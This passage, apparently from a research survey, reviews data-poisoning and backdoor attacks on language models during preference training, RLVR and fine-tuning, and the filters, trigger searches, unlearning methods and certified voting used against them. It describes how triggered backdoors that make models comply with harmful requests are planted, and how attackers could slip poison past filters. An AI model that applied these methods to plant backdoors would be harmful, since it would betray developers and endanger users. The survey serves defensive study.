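Developers usually train the embeddings along with the rest of the model, and Kusaka and colleagues' argument then no longer holds, for two reasons. The matrix Φ changes during training, so label changes that were equivalent at the start may not be equivalent at the end. Several reward models may also fit the same labels equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the algorithm.

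They therefore weaken the definition of success, requiring only that the target be one of the best-fitting reward models. In the worst case for the victim, the n conditions reduce to one, and the attack could require very little poisoning. This gives defenders a minimum amount of poisoning below which the attack can't succeed, but reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee success.

The researchers calculated the label changes as if the initial embeddings were fixed, then used DPO to train three models of up to 13 billion parameters. They started from a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of the labels. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It did not reduce the number on a dataset with fewer training pairs than embedding entries.

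Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, RankPoison's original flips made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer, while the smaller set made them only 27% longer. Dropping 30% of the original flips at random might have worked as well there. On the mid-sized dataset, the smaller set kept most or all of the attack's effect.

### Poisoned pairs with correct labels

A second annotator can catch flipped labels by judging the pairs again, but data with correct labels can still be poisoned. Logit-linear selection, for instance, uses unaltered preference pairs. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, altered only the pictures in preference data for models that answer questions about images. In one attack, they took photographs of green traffic lights, with "green" correctly marked as better than "red", and changed the pixels slightly, using gradient matching to push the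 model towards calling red lights green.

A hidden attack that poisoned 2% of the data made a 2-billion-parameter model give the wrong colour for 98.0% of unaltered photographs of red lights, compared with 98.5% when labels were openly flipped. In two other tasks, the hidden attack succeeded 79.8% and 66.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% and 64.0% for flipped labels. Checking the labels would therefore have done little to reduce the danger. The attacker needs the starting model's weights, and the attack relies on small pixel changes that have no direct equivalent in text.

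### Attackers at several training stages

An attacker may also poison more than one stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals, then trained it on preference data with DPO or with a reward model and PPO. In the fine-tuning data, they added a trigger to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. In the preference data, they added the same trigger to some prompts and flipped their preference labels.

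Poisoning 2% of the refusals gave an attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning, but preference training of either kind on clean data reduced it to almost zero. A developer who tested the finished model might conclude that the backdoor was gone. The table shows the results for the smallest model when the DPO preference data was also poisoned.

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
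|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues present the second and third rows as two ways to use a 1.5% poisoning budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples. The preference dataset, which Pathmanathan and colleagues also used, has about 42,500 pairs, so 1% of it is about 425 pairs and 1.5% is about 640. The split attack therefore used roughly 30% fewer poisoned examples, and it succeeded more often.

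With PPO, poisoning either 2% of the refusals or 5% of the preference pairs alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked on the three larger models but failed completely on Qwen3 1.7B. Testing one stage at a time can therefore give false reassurance, which Sanderson and colleagues call the single-attacker illusion. The term fits PPO better than DPO, where an attacker who poisoned only the preference data already reached 92.8%.

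A clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO did not restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO with a poisoned reward model.

Attackers who used different triggers also gained little from each other. In one test on Llama, a clean reward model gave the finished model's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. So the combined threat comes mainly from one attacker with access to several datasets, or from several attackers who agree on a trigger.

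### When a program checks the answers

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, arguing that its rewards come from an automatic check, so there are no preference labels to poison. GRPO does lack these labels, but that does not make its training safe from poisoning.

The protection comes from the source of the reward, not from GRPO, which also works with learned rewards. *G3PO* (2026) uses as its baseline a model trained with GRPO on the sum of two scores, one from a program that checks answers and one from a learned reward model. When training ran three times as long as usual, the baseline's answers became 2.4 times as long and its accuracy fell by 1.6 points, a sign that it had learned to exploit the reward model's score. An attacker who poisons a reward model's training data can still influence the language model.

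Checking programs also depend on data from people, such as reference answers and tests for code. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on reference answers that were all wrong and found its accuracy 8% to 10% lower than with correct ones. Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses, but at least 16% of the answers they treated as wrong were right. Zhu and Kang also found real errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset of database queries, and training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. An attacker would need many wrong answers to do this much damage, since making 10% of the mathematics answers wrong lowered accuracy by only about 1.5%.

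Poisoning the prompts is more efficient. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor with 200 poisoned items, about 2% of the training data, without changing the checking program. Their prompts combined a checkable task with a harmful request, so a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the task. After this training on mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B complied with 76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 11% for the same model trained on clean problems. Without the trigger, the two models were about equally safe. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned items rather than their share of the data.

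Part of the effect comes from the trigger itself, a long set of instructions that works as a weak jailbreak. On one benchmark, the trigger raised an unpoisoned Qwen2.5 7B's compliance from 2% to 18%, and poisoned training raised it to 59%. The trigger's length makes it easier to detect. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect, while RLHF was the hardest method to poison.

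Sanderson and colleagues mention one exception to their argument, decentralised training, in which computers that the developer doesn't control generate some of the answers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) explains that a correct solution earns a high reward even if it also contains malicious text. Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the model learns the malicious text along with the solution.

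## Finding and cleaning poisoned data before training

Before training, a developer can search a dataset for poison or rewrite the dataset so that any poison stops working. A filter needs a measurable difference between poisoned and clean examples. Researchers have looked for one in the examples' embeddings, gradients and wording, and in what a model learns from the dataset as a whole. Some filters have removed every poisoned example in tests, but mostly when the poison was fairly easy to distinguish from clean data.

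### Embeddings that stand apart

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to filter poisoned examples out of a classifier's training data. The developer trains a network on the untrusted data, then runs every training example through it and records the example's representation in the last hidden layer. For each label, the developer compresses these representations to a few numbers each and splits them into two groups with k-means, which puts each one in the group with the nearest centre. If an attacker has added a trigger to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, the network recognises real speed limit signs by their appearance and the poisoned pictures by the trigger, so their representations differ. In the original tests, the split separated poisoned from clean examples with over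 99% accuracy.

However, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library that includes the method, points out that k-means always produces two groups, even when there is no poison. The developer therefore has to check whether the split means anything. One sign of poison is that one group is much smaller than the other. Another is a high silhouette score, which measures how well the groups are separated. A vector's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the other group. With a = 1, the score is 0.8 when b = 5 but only 0.2 when b = 1.25.

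Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the variance of the representations instead of clusters. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the representations and subtract their mean, so that they are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((h − h̄) · v)², where h is its representation and h̄ is the mean.
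5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the developer thinks could be poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose ten examples share a label. Four clean ones are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisoned ones are at (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0), and subtracting it moves the clean examples to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The variance is 4 horizontally and 0.8 vertically, so v, the direction of greatest variance, is horizontal. Each example's score is its squared component along v, which is 1 for the clean examples and 16 for the poisoned ones. The developer removes the three examples with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

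If the poisoned examples are at (1, 0) instead, the horizontal variance is only 0.16, so v is vertical. The clean examples now score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the developer removes three clean examples and keeps all the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group. At a 5% share, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.1% about 77. Rare poison is harder to find this way because a few examples barely affect the direction of greatest variance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the poison at (5, 0) falls slightly short of it, with a squared distance of 25 instead of 30.

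In most tests on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned pictures added to a class of 5,000, the method left at most a handful of them in the data. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method failed when applied directly to the pixels, so it relies on the network having learned to represent the trigger strongly.

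Both methods are harder to use on language models because the training examples don't come with a small set of labels. If a developer treats a whole instruction dataset as one group, differences in subject, language and format may account for far more of the variance than the poison does, as in the example with poison at (1, 0).

### Using gradients as a filter

Gradients can be practical for finding poison even when using them to craft it takes too much computing. An attacker has to work out how each edit would change the trained model, whereas a developer can compute one ordinary gradient per example on a fixed model. The developer also has access to the model and data, which an attacker would have to guess, and doesn't edit the text, so it doesn't matter that words can't be changed by small amounts. The gradients only have to rank the examples, so some error is acceptable if harmful examples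 tend to rank higher.

Full gradients would still take up too much storage for a large dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compress each gradient before it exists in full. In one layer, the gradient is a sum of products δxᵀ over the tokens, where x is the layer's input and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. They shorten x and δ to 32 numbers each with fixed random matrices, then multiply them, which gives a 32 by 32 matrix. They approximate that matrix by the product uvᵀ of two vectors, so 64 numbers represent the layer. The similarity of two examples is the sum over layers of

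(u · u′)(v · v′).

This equals the dot product of the two approximate gradients. For example, if u = (1, 2), v = (3, 1), u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1), the formula gives 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry and adding the results also gives 8.

Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They also left out the inverse Hessian, arguing that a ranking doesn't need it. Leaving it out can change the ranking, but the filter worked without it, which is a better justification.

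The filter ranks examples by their similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. Reddy and colleagues removed the most similar 20% and fine-tuned three models on the rest. They then attacked each model with strings of tokens optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after this filtering, after training on all the data, and after removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe.

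| Model | All data | Language-model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also did better than the ranking He and colleagues had used to pick harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. After filtering, scores on general, coding, mathematics and medical benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The two filters worked differently on the three maths subsets, with the judge removing 15.4% to 15.6% of each and the gradient filter removing 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another.

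Nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, so the experiment shows that gradients can find ordinary data that weakens safety, but not that they would find an attacker's examples. The developer also has to know what behaviour to look for, because a filter based on unsafe answers would not necessarily find examples that promote a brand.

Reddy and colleagues ran a test closer to poisoning, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored each example by its similarity to the model's harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Both models had already trained on the insecure code, so these results are better evidence for tracing a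 problem after training than for preventing one.

### Gradients that spread in many directions

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, describe a gradient filter that needs no examples of the bad behaviour. For each training example, it takes part of the gradient of the model's output layer and calculates the 16 largest singular values, which measure the gradient's strength in separate directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is the normalised entropy

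H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The score is 0 when one direction dominates completely and 1 when all are equally strong. If there are two directions, with 0.9 and 0.1 of the total strength, the score is 0.47. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because they train the model on both the normal task and the response to the trigger. The filter looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes every example above it.

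In tests of four backdoor attacks on four question-answering datasets with Llama 2 7B, with 10% of the examples poisoned, the filter removed every poisoned example. Attack success, which had ranged from 50% to 99%, fell to zero in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. The filter also found all the poison at rates from 1% to 90%, whereas two filters based on clustering did poorly when most of the data was poisoned. The calculation takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or 6 to 14 hours for a million examples.

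The result may depend heavily on the attacks tested, all four of which added the same phrase with a link to the end of an answer. The output layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token that counts towards the loss, and in fine-tuning these are usually the answer's tokens. The gradient for a two-token answer therefore has at most two non-zero singular values, and adding a phrase allows more. The filter may partly be measuring the answer's length. If so, it would miss poisoned examples whose answers are as short as the clean ones.

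### Screening the text

A simpler method is to have a language model read each example and flag anything suspicious, which can work well when the poison is visible in the text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a published backdoor dataset with an unusual trigger and harmful answers, and the model found every poisoned example. A filter for unusually frequent words also found them all. But the model also flagged 6% of the other examples in that dataset, some of them undesirable for other reasons, and 7.8% of a separate clean dataset.

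Poisoned answers can also be detected by how closely they resemble one another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, represent each answer by its words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other answers. The poisoned answers form tight clusters because they repeat the same malicious content, while clean answers are spread out. An attacker who varies the answers would weaken this signal.

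### Rewriting every example

Using another model to reword the whole dataset avoids the need to decide which examples are poisoned. Rewording may remove an unusual trigger or make a harmful answer harmless. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) improves on plain rewriting by showing the rewriting model what harmless text looks like. For each training example, the method compares embeddings to retrieve the most similar texts from a trusted collection. It adds these texts and safety instructions to the rewriting model's input alongside the example, and the output replaces the original in training.

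They tested five backdoor attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows the attacks' average success rate.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Safety instructions only | Instructions and harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.5% | 50.3% | 45.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.1% | 37.7% | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 16.5% |
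| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 44.6% |
| Average | 74.6% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 30.7% |

Even paraphrasing nearly halved the average success rate, probably because it changes the wording of triggers. The harmless texts lowered the rate further, but the attacks still succeeded almost a third of the time.

The difference was larger for poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and measured how often they complied with 323 harmful requests. Average compliance was 69% without a defence, 62% with paraphrasing and 31% with the full method. Paraphrasing alone does little because a paraphrased harmful answer is still harmful. Even the full method did not restore the models' original safety. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.1% of the requests before poisoning and 33.4% after training on the rewritten data.

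To test whether rewriting harms useful training, they rewrote LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions, and compared models trained on the original and rewritten versions. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from practically unchanged to 1.5 points higher with the rewritten data. These benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning that the models had before fine-tuning, so they might not reveal the loss of specialised facts or an unusual style. In one test, rewriting increased the total time for preparation, training and evaluation from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.

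Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that rewriting can lower the quality of data and introduce new triggers. TextCloak gives reason for caution, because readers found its damaging rewrites almost as good as the originals. Rewriting is also meant to preserve meaning, so a false claim in ordinary prose may survive it, as most of Graf and colleagues' planted claims did.

### Describing what a dataset teaches

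When each example carries only a tiny part of a hidden trait, a developer may learn more by examining the dataset as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that best fits a dataset. The resulting prompt describes in words what the data would teach a model.

Searching directly for words is difficult, so SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a sequence of 128 adjustable vectors used in place of a system prompt. Gradient descent changes these vectors to make the dataset's answers more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors don't correspond to words, so SALVE then has the model repeat its system prompt. Since the reply is often generic, SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 64 possible continuations, tests how well each resulting prompt predicts a sample of 256 training examples, and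 keeps the best four.

The researchers tested it on number lists from teacher models prompted to love one of four animals. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 17 for an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words. Seven other search methods never named the right animal, although most found strings that predicted the data better than an empty prompt. Those strings were mostly gibberish, so a developer may learn nothing from a prompt that fits the data well.

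SALVE also worked on preference data chosen by logit-linear selection to make models sycophantic or malicious. It recovered prompts by minimising the DPO loss, and a second language model read each prompt and guessed five ways training might change behaviour. For almost all the models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the second model could usually guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen preference data almost never led it to guess these traits. SALVE found the traits even when the model it used was unrelated to the one that selected the data.

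A developer who doesn't know the trait would still have to decide which of the three runs to trust. Recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. A single prompt may also describe only a dataset's strongest effect, and the main tests used datasets built entirely to carry one trait. A small amount of poison in a large, varied dataset would be harder to find. Even a correct description doesn't identify the examples responsible, though it could provide the target behaviour that a gradient filter needs.

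### False alarms and lost data

No filter yet gives a reliable guarantee, since Draganov and colleagues found that some poison survived all eleven data-level defences they tested.

False alarms are a problem even for filters that find all the poison. On datasets without any poison, GradSentry removed 2.8% of the examples on average, compared with 21% and 27% for the two clustering filters. At that 2.8% rate, filtering a million examples that include 250 poisoned ones would remove about 28,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the removed examples would be poisoned, so checking them by hand would be slow. The spectral method also removes many clean examples, because the developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose and has to filter every class. For CIFAR-10, allowing for 250 poisoned pictures means removing 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total.

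Benchmark results after removing a fifth of Tulu 3 suggest that losing clean data may do little harm when the remaining data covers the same material. But the losses can be very uneven. GradSentry removed 0.06% of the clean examples from one question-answering dataset and 10.6% from another. Most examples on a rare subject could be lost without much change in average benchmark scores.

### Records of where data came from

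Draganov and colleagues recommend combining filters with provenance records and audits of the trained model. A provenance record lists where each example came from, when the developer obtained it and how it was processed. If one source turns out to be poisoned, the developer can remove everything from it without identifying each poisoned example.

Provenance records can also expose poison made entirely of genuine data, such as a selected subset of a preference dataset. A developer who compared the subset with the original would see that most pairs are missing, and could ask why or use the original instead. Provenance helps less with web pages, because a planted comment on a reputable site has the same recorded source as the rest of the page.

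### How to test a filter

The share of poison that a filter finds doesn't show whether the attack still works. Tran and colleagues' method missed 57 poisoned pictures, too few for the backdoor to work. But a filter that removes 99% of 1,000 poisoned examples leaves ten, which was enough for some of the narrow attacks in *PoisonForge*. A useful test therefore involves training a model on the filtered data and measuring attack success and ordinary performance. It also needs a comparison model, like the one Reddy and colleagues included, trained on data with the same number of examples removed at random, to separate the effect of the filter from that of having less data.

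Tests should use poison as rare as it would be in a real attack. The lowest poison rate in GradSentry's tests was 1%, thousands of times the share in the 250-document experiment. Tests should also include clean datasets and poison that has no fixed trigger or repeated answer.

Finally, the attacker in the test should know how the filter works and search for the poison sets that do the most damage after passing it, since random sets are often weak. Zhao and colleagues tried a limited version of this by adding neutral sentences to the poisoned questions and more of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. But they kept the malicious phrase, so an attacker who replaced it with a short, varied answer might get more examples past the filter.

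## Detecting and repairing a poisoned model

Poisoned data may get past the filters, and many developers start from a model that someone else trained, so they have to examine the finished model. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Other methods depend on what the developer has, such as the training data, a clean version of the model or an example of the bad behaviour.

### Searching for a trigger

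Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether a defender can find a trigger with only the model's weights and a suspicion about what the backdoor does. They fine-tuned about 800 poisoned models from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and 10% in most cases. Each backdoor had one of four objectives:

- complying with harmful requests
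- labelling harmful requests as safe
- answering in a strongly negative tone
- speaking badly of one famous person

A plain search worked best. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, the model had barely learned the backdoor. But a real search would be harder, because the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates and inserted it in the same position as in training. If a trigger consisted of two of these tokens, a defender would have 576 million pairs to test.

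Hughes and colleagues give no overall detection or false-alarm rate, but some of their results show how serious false alarms can be. In one poisoned Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. In a Qwen3 4B model that labelled requests, 97% of random candidates changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Gradient-based searches never recovered a trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

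To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much small input changes affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened this link much more than most jailbreaks did. Discarding candidate triggers that left more than 80% of the link intact removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the paper's method section sets the limit at 70%, so the 80% limit still needs to be tested on new models.

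The attack on a famous person has no trigger word, since the model responds negatively whenever that person comes up. The strongest version of the attack succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the base model. A token search can't find this backdoor unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Some poisoned models' scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10 points, but a defender needs a clean version of the model to notice the shift.

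### Scanning without a list of candidates

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, so they don't have to guess the trigger. They then reconstruct the trigger from these fragments, using unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities. Their scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

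The scanner relies on a fixed trigger phrase, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by any text that shows an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to this trigger.

A defender who has the original model can compare its weights with those of the fine-tuned version. Khilar ranked tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them relative to several clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But an attacker who knows the measure can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

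In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a one-page summary of the weight changes in a model with 270 million parameters. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When the summary instead compared outputs from before and after the weight changes on six ordinary tasks, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Weight analysis therefore had no advantage over a very short test that ran the model.

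### Reconstructing a trigger with a reward

Defenders can use rewards to find triggers, much as attackers use them to find effective poison. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers. The defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned or which label the attacker wants.

The method first identifies the target label. Poisoned examples are easy to learn, so the model's confidence in them changes sharply early in training. Zhang and colleagues take the 5% of examples with the largest changes and pick their most common label, ŷ. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then reads examples with that label and proposes a pattern that might be the trigger. It inserts the pattern into examples with other labels, and the victim model classifies the results. If G(x; p) is example x after Llama has altered it under instructions p, the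 reward is the average of

log P(ŷ | G(x; p)).

An altered text scores −3.9 if the victim gives it the target label with probability 0.02, and −0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Llama uses these scores to revise its instructions, while its weights stay the same. Finally, the defender inserts the recovered pattern into the training examples, keeps their original labels and retrains the classifier, which teaches it that the pattern doesn't determine the label.

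Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence, a writing style and a grammatical structure) on three datasets, with 20% of the examples poisoned. The method reduced average attack success from 93.3% to 14.3%, while the best of four other defences left it at 28.0%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, though in the worst case it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. In tests on one dataset, removing the reward raised attack success by 8 points for the rare word and by 44 to 71 points for the other triggers. A rare word is probably easy to spot by reading the examples, whereas finding a style or structure takes trial and error.

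The attacked model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, and every test used at least 10% poisoned data. At the poisoning rates in the 250-document experiment, Llama would almost never be given a poisoned example from which to infer the pattern.

### Why classifiers are easier

A classifier has few labels, so a defender looking for a trigger can test each label as the attacker's target and score candidate triggers by the probability the model gives that label. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, so a defender who doesn't know the target answer has no single probability to maximise. Even a defender who knows the type of behaviour will find jailbreaks that produce it without any backdoor. Khilar notes that gradient methods reached a recall of about 0.16 in a public competition on trigger recovery, no better than guessing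 random sentences.

The exact trigger may be the wrong thing to look for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on phrases for one American politician responded to the names of other politicians up to 97% of the time. An approximate match may be enough for repair, but accepting one makes success harder to define.

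Researchers are also trying methods designed for generative models. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched a model's hidden representations for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

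### Tracing bad behaviour to its data

Sometimes a defender has seen the attack work, for instance when a system misread a particular stop sign. An influence function should then identify the training examples responsible, but in practice it also picks out many clean ones. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard influence estimates with its own method on image networks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned, so picking at random would give a precision of 1%.

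| Method | Corner patch: poison found | Corner patch: precision | Gradient matching: poison found | Gradient matching: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 93.6% | 1.9% | 49.8% | 1.0% |
| EK-FAC | 67.1% | 2.8% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| Delta-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | 19.4% | 3.3% |

The standard influence estimates were no more precise than chance against gradient matching. One likely reason is that clean pictures of the target class also support the wrong answer. If a network mistakes a bird for a dog, the ordinary dog pictures in its training data contributed to that mistake too, so a high influence score doesn't distinguish them from poison.

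Delta-Influence measures how each training picture's influence score changes when the defender alters the misclassified picture. The defender gives the misclassified picture a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recalculates the scores. This breaks the connection between the poison and the wrong answer, so the influence of poisoned pictures drops each time. A clean picture's influence may drop after one alteration but usually not after all of them, so the method flags only pictures whose influence drops sharply in nearly every repetition. If a clean picture had a 30% chance of a sharp drop in each of ten independent repetitions, only about six in a million would drop sharply in all ten. The real repetitions are far from independent, since the method still flagged about 2,300 clean pictures along with 496 poisoned ones on the patch attack.

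Retraining without the flagged pictures reduced attack success to below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. The next best methods did so in three. In the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, the method found 19.4% of the poison. Removing that portion eliminated the attack, while removing the other 80.6% left it fully effective. A few examples thus caused nearly all of the effect, which is consistent with the large differences between poison sets that Muhamed and colleagues found.

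Li and colleagues did not test any language models. With a language model, a defender would have to choose a different answer instead of a random label. The defender also needs a confirmed case of the attack. Starting from a known poisoned training image failed on CIFAR-10.

### Unlearning and further training

Once a developer has found the poison, the most thorough repair is to train a new model without it. Li and colleagues compared this with four methods that need less computation. Continuing to train the old model on the remaining data worked about as well. Pushing the model away from the flagged examples, or weakening the weights most associated with them, also removed the attacks but reduced accuracy much more, because most of the flagged examples were clean. The fourth method failed to remove the poison's effect. Finding only part of the poison can be useless. The team cites earlier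 work in which removing a random half left even a simple patch attack in place.

A developer who doesn't have the poisoned examples can only train the model further and hope that the backdoor fades, as it did at varying speeds in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that a short run of training on about 84 million tokens of clean text left the backdoors intact. But when they inserted one backdoor's trigger into 1% of these texts and kept the ordinary continuation, training on about 200 of the altered texts removed that backdoor.

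This repair also removed some of the other backdoors. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also stopped a different trigger from switching it to French. Bouger and colleagues found that this happened when the two repairs changed the model's hidden representations in similar ways. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore strings of rare words, which would not help against a trigger in ordinary language.

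A developer could exploit this by planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced attack success to about 1%. In 115 experiments on agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that planting a harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it then removed almost all the rest. When several backdoors had been planted together, unlearning a known one removed 52 of 60 others.

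Traces of a backdoor can remain in a model after the behaviour has stopped, and removing them may not stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response to it. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Deleting parts of the network, known as pruning, is also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens), which halved the success of the compliance attack but lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by about a quarter. With heavier pruning, the negative-tone backdoor became more active, even though the knowledge score fell to chance.

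### Guarantees from voting

A repair that passes every known test may still fail against a new attack. Certified defences instead prove a limit on what any attacker can do within stated assumptions. The standard approach divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two. If V₁ and V₂ are their vote counts, the result is safe against k poisoned examples whenever

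V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

With 500 models and a vote of 400 to 60, the gap is 340 and the guarantee covers 169 poisoned examples, whatever they contain.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended this to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of agents choosing tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

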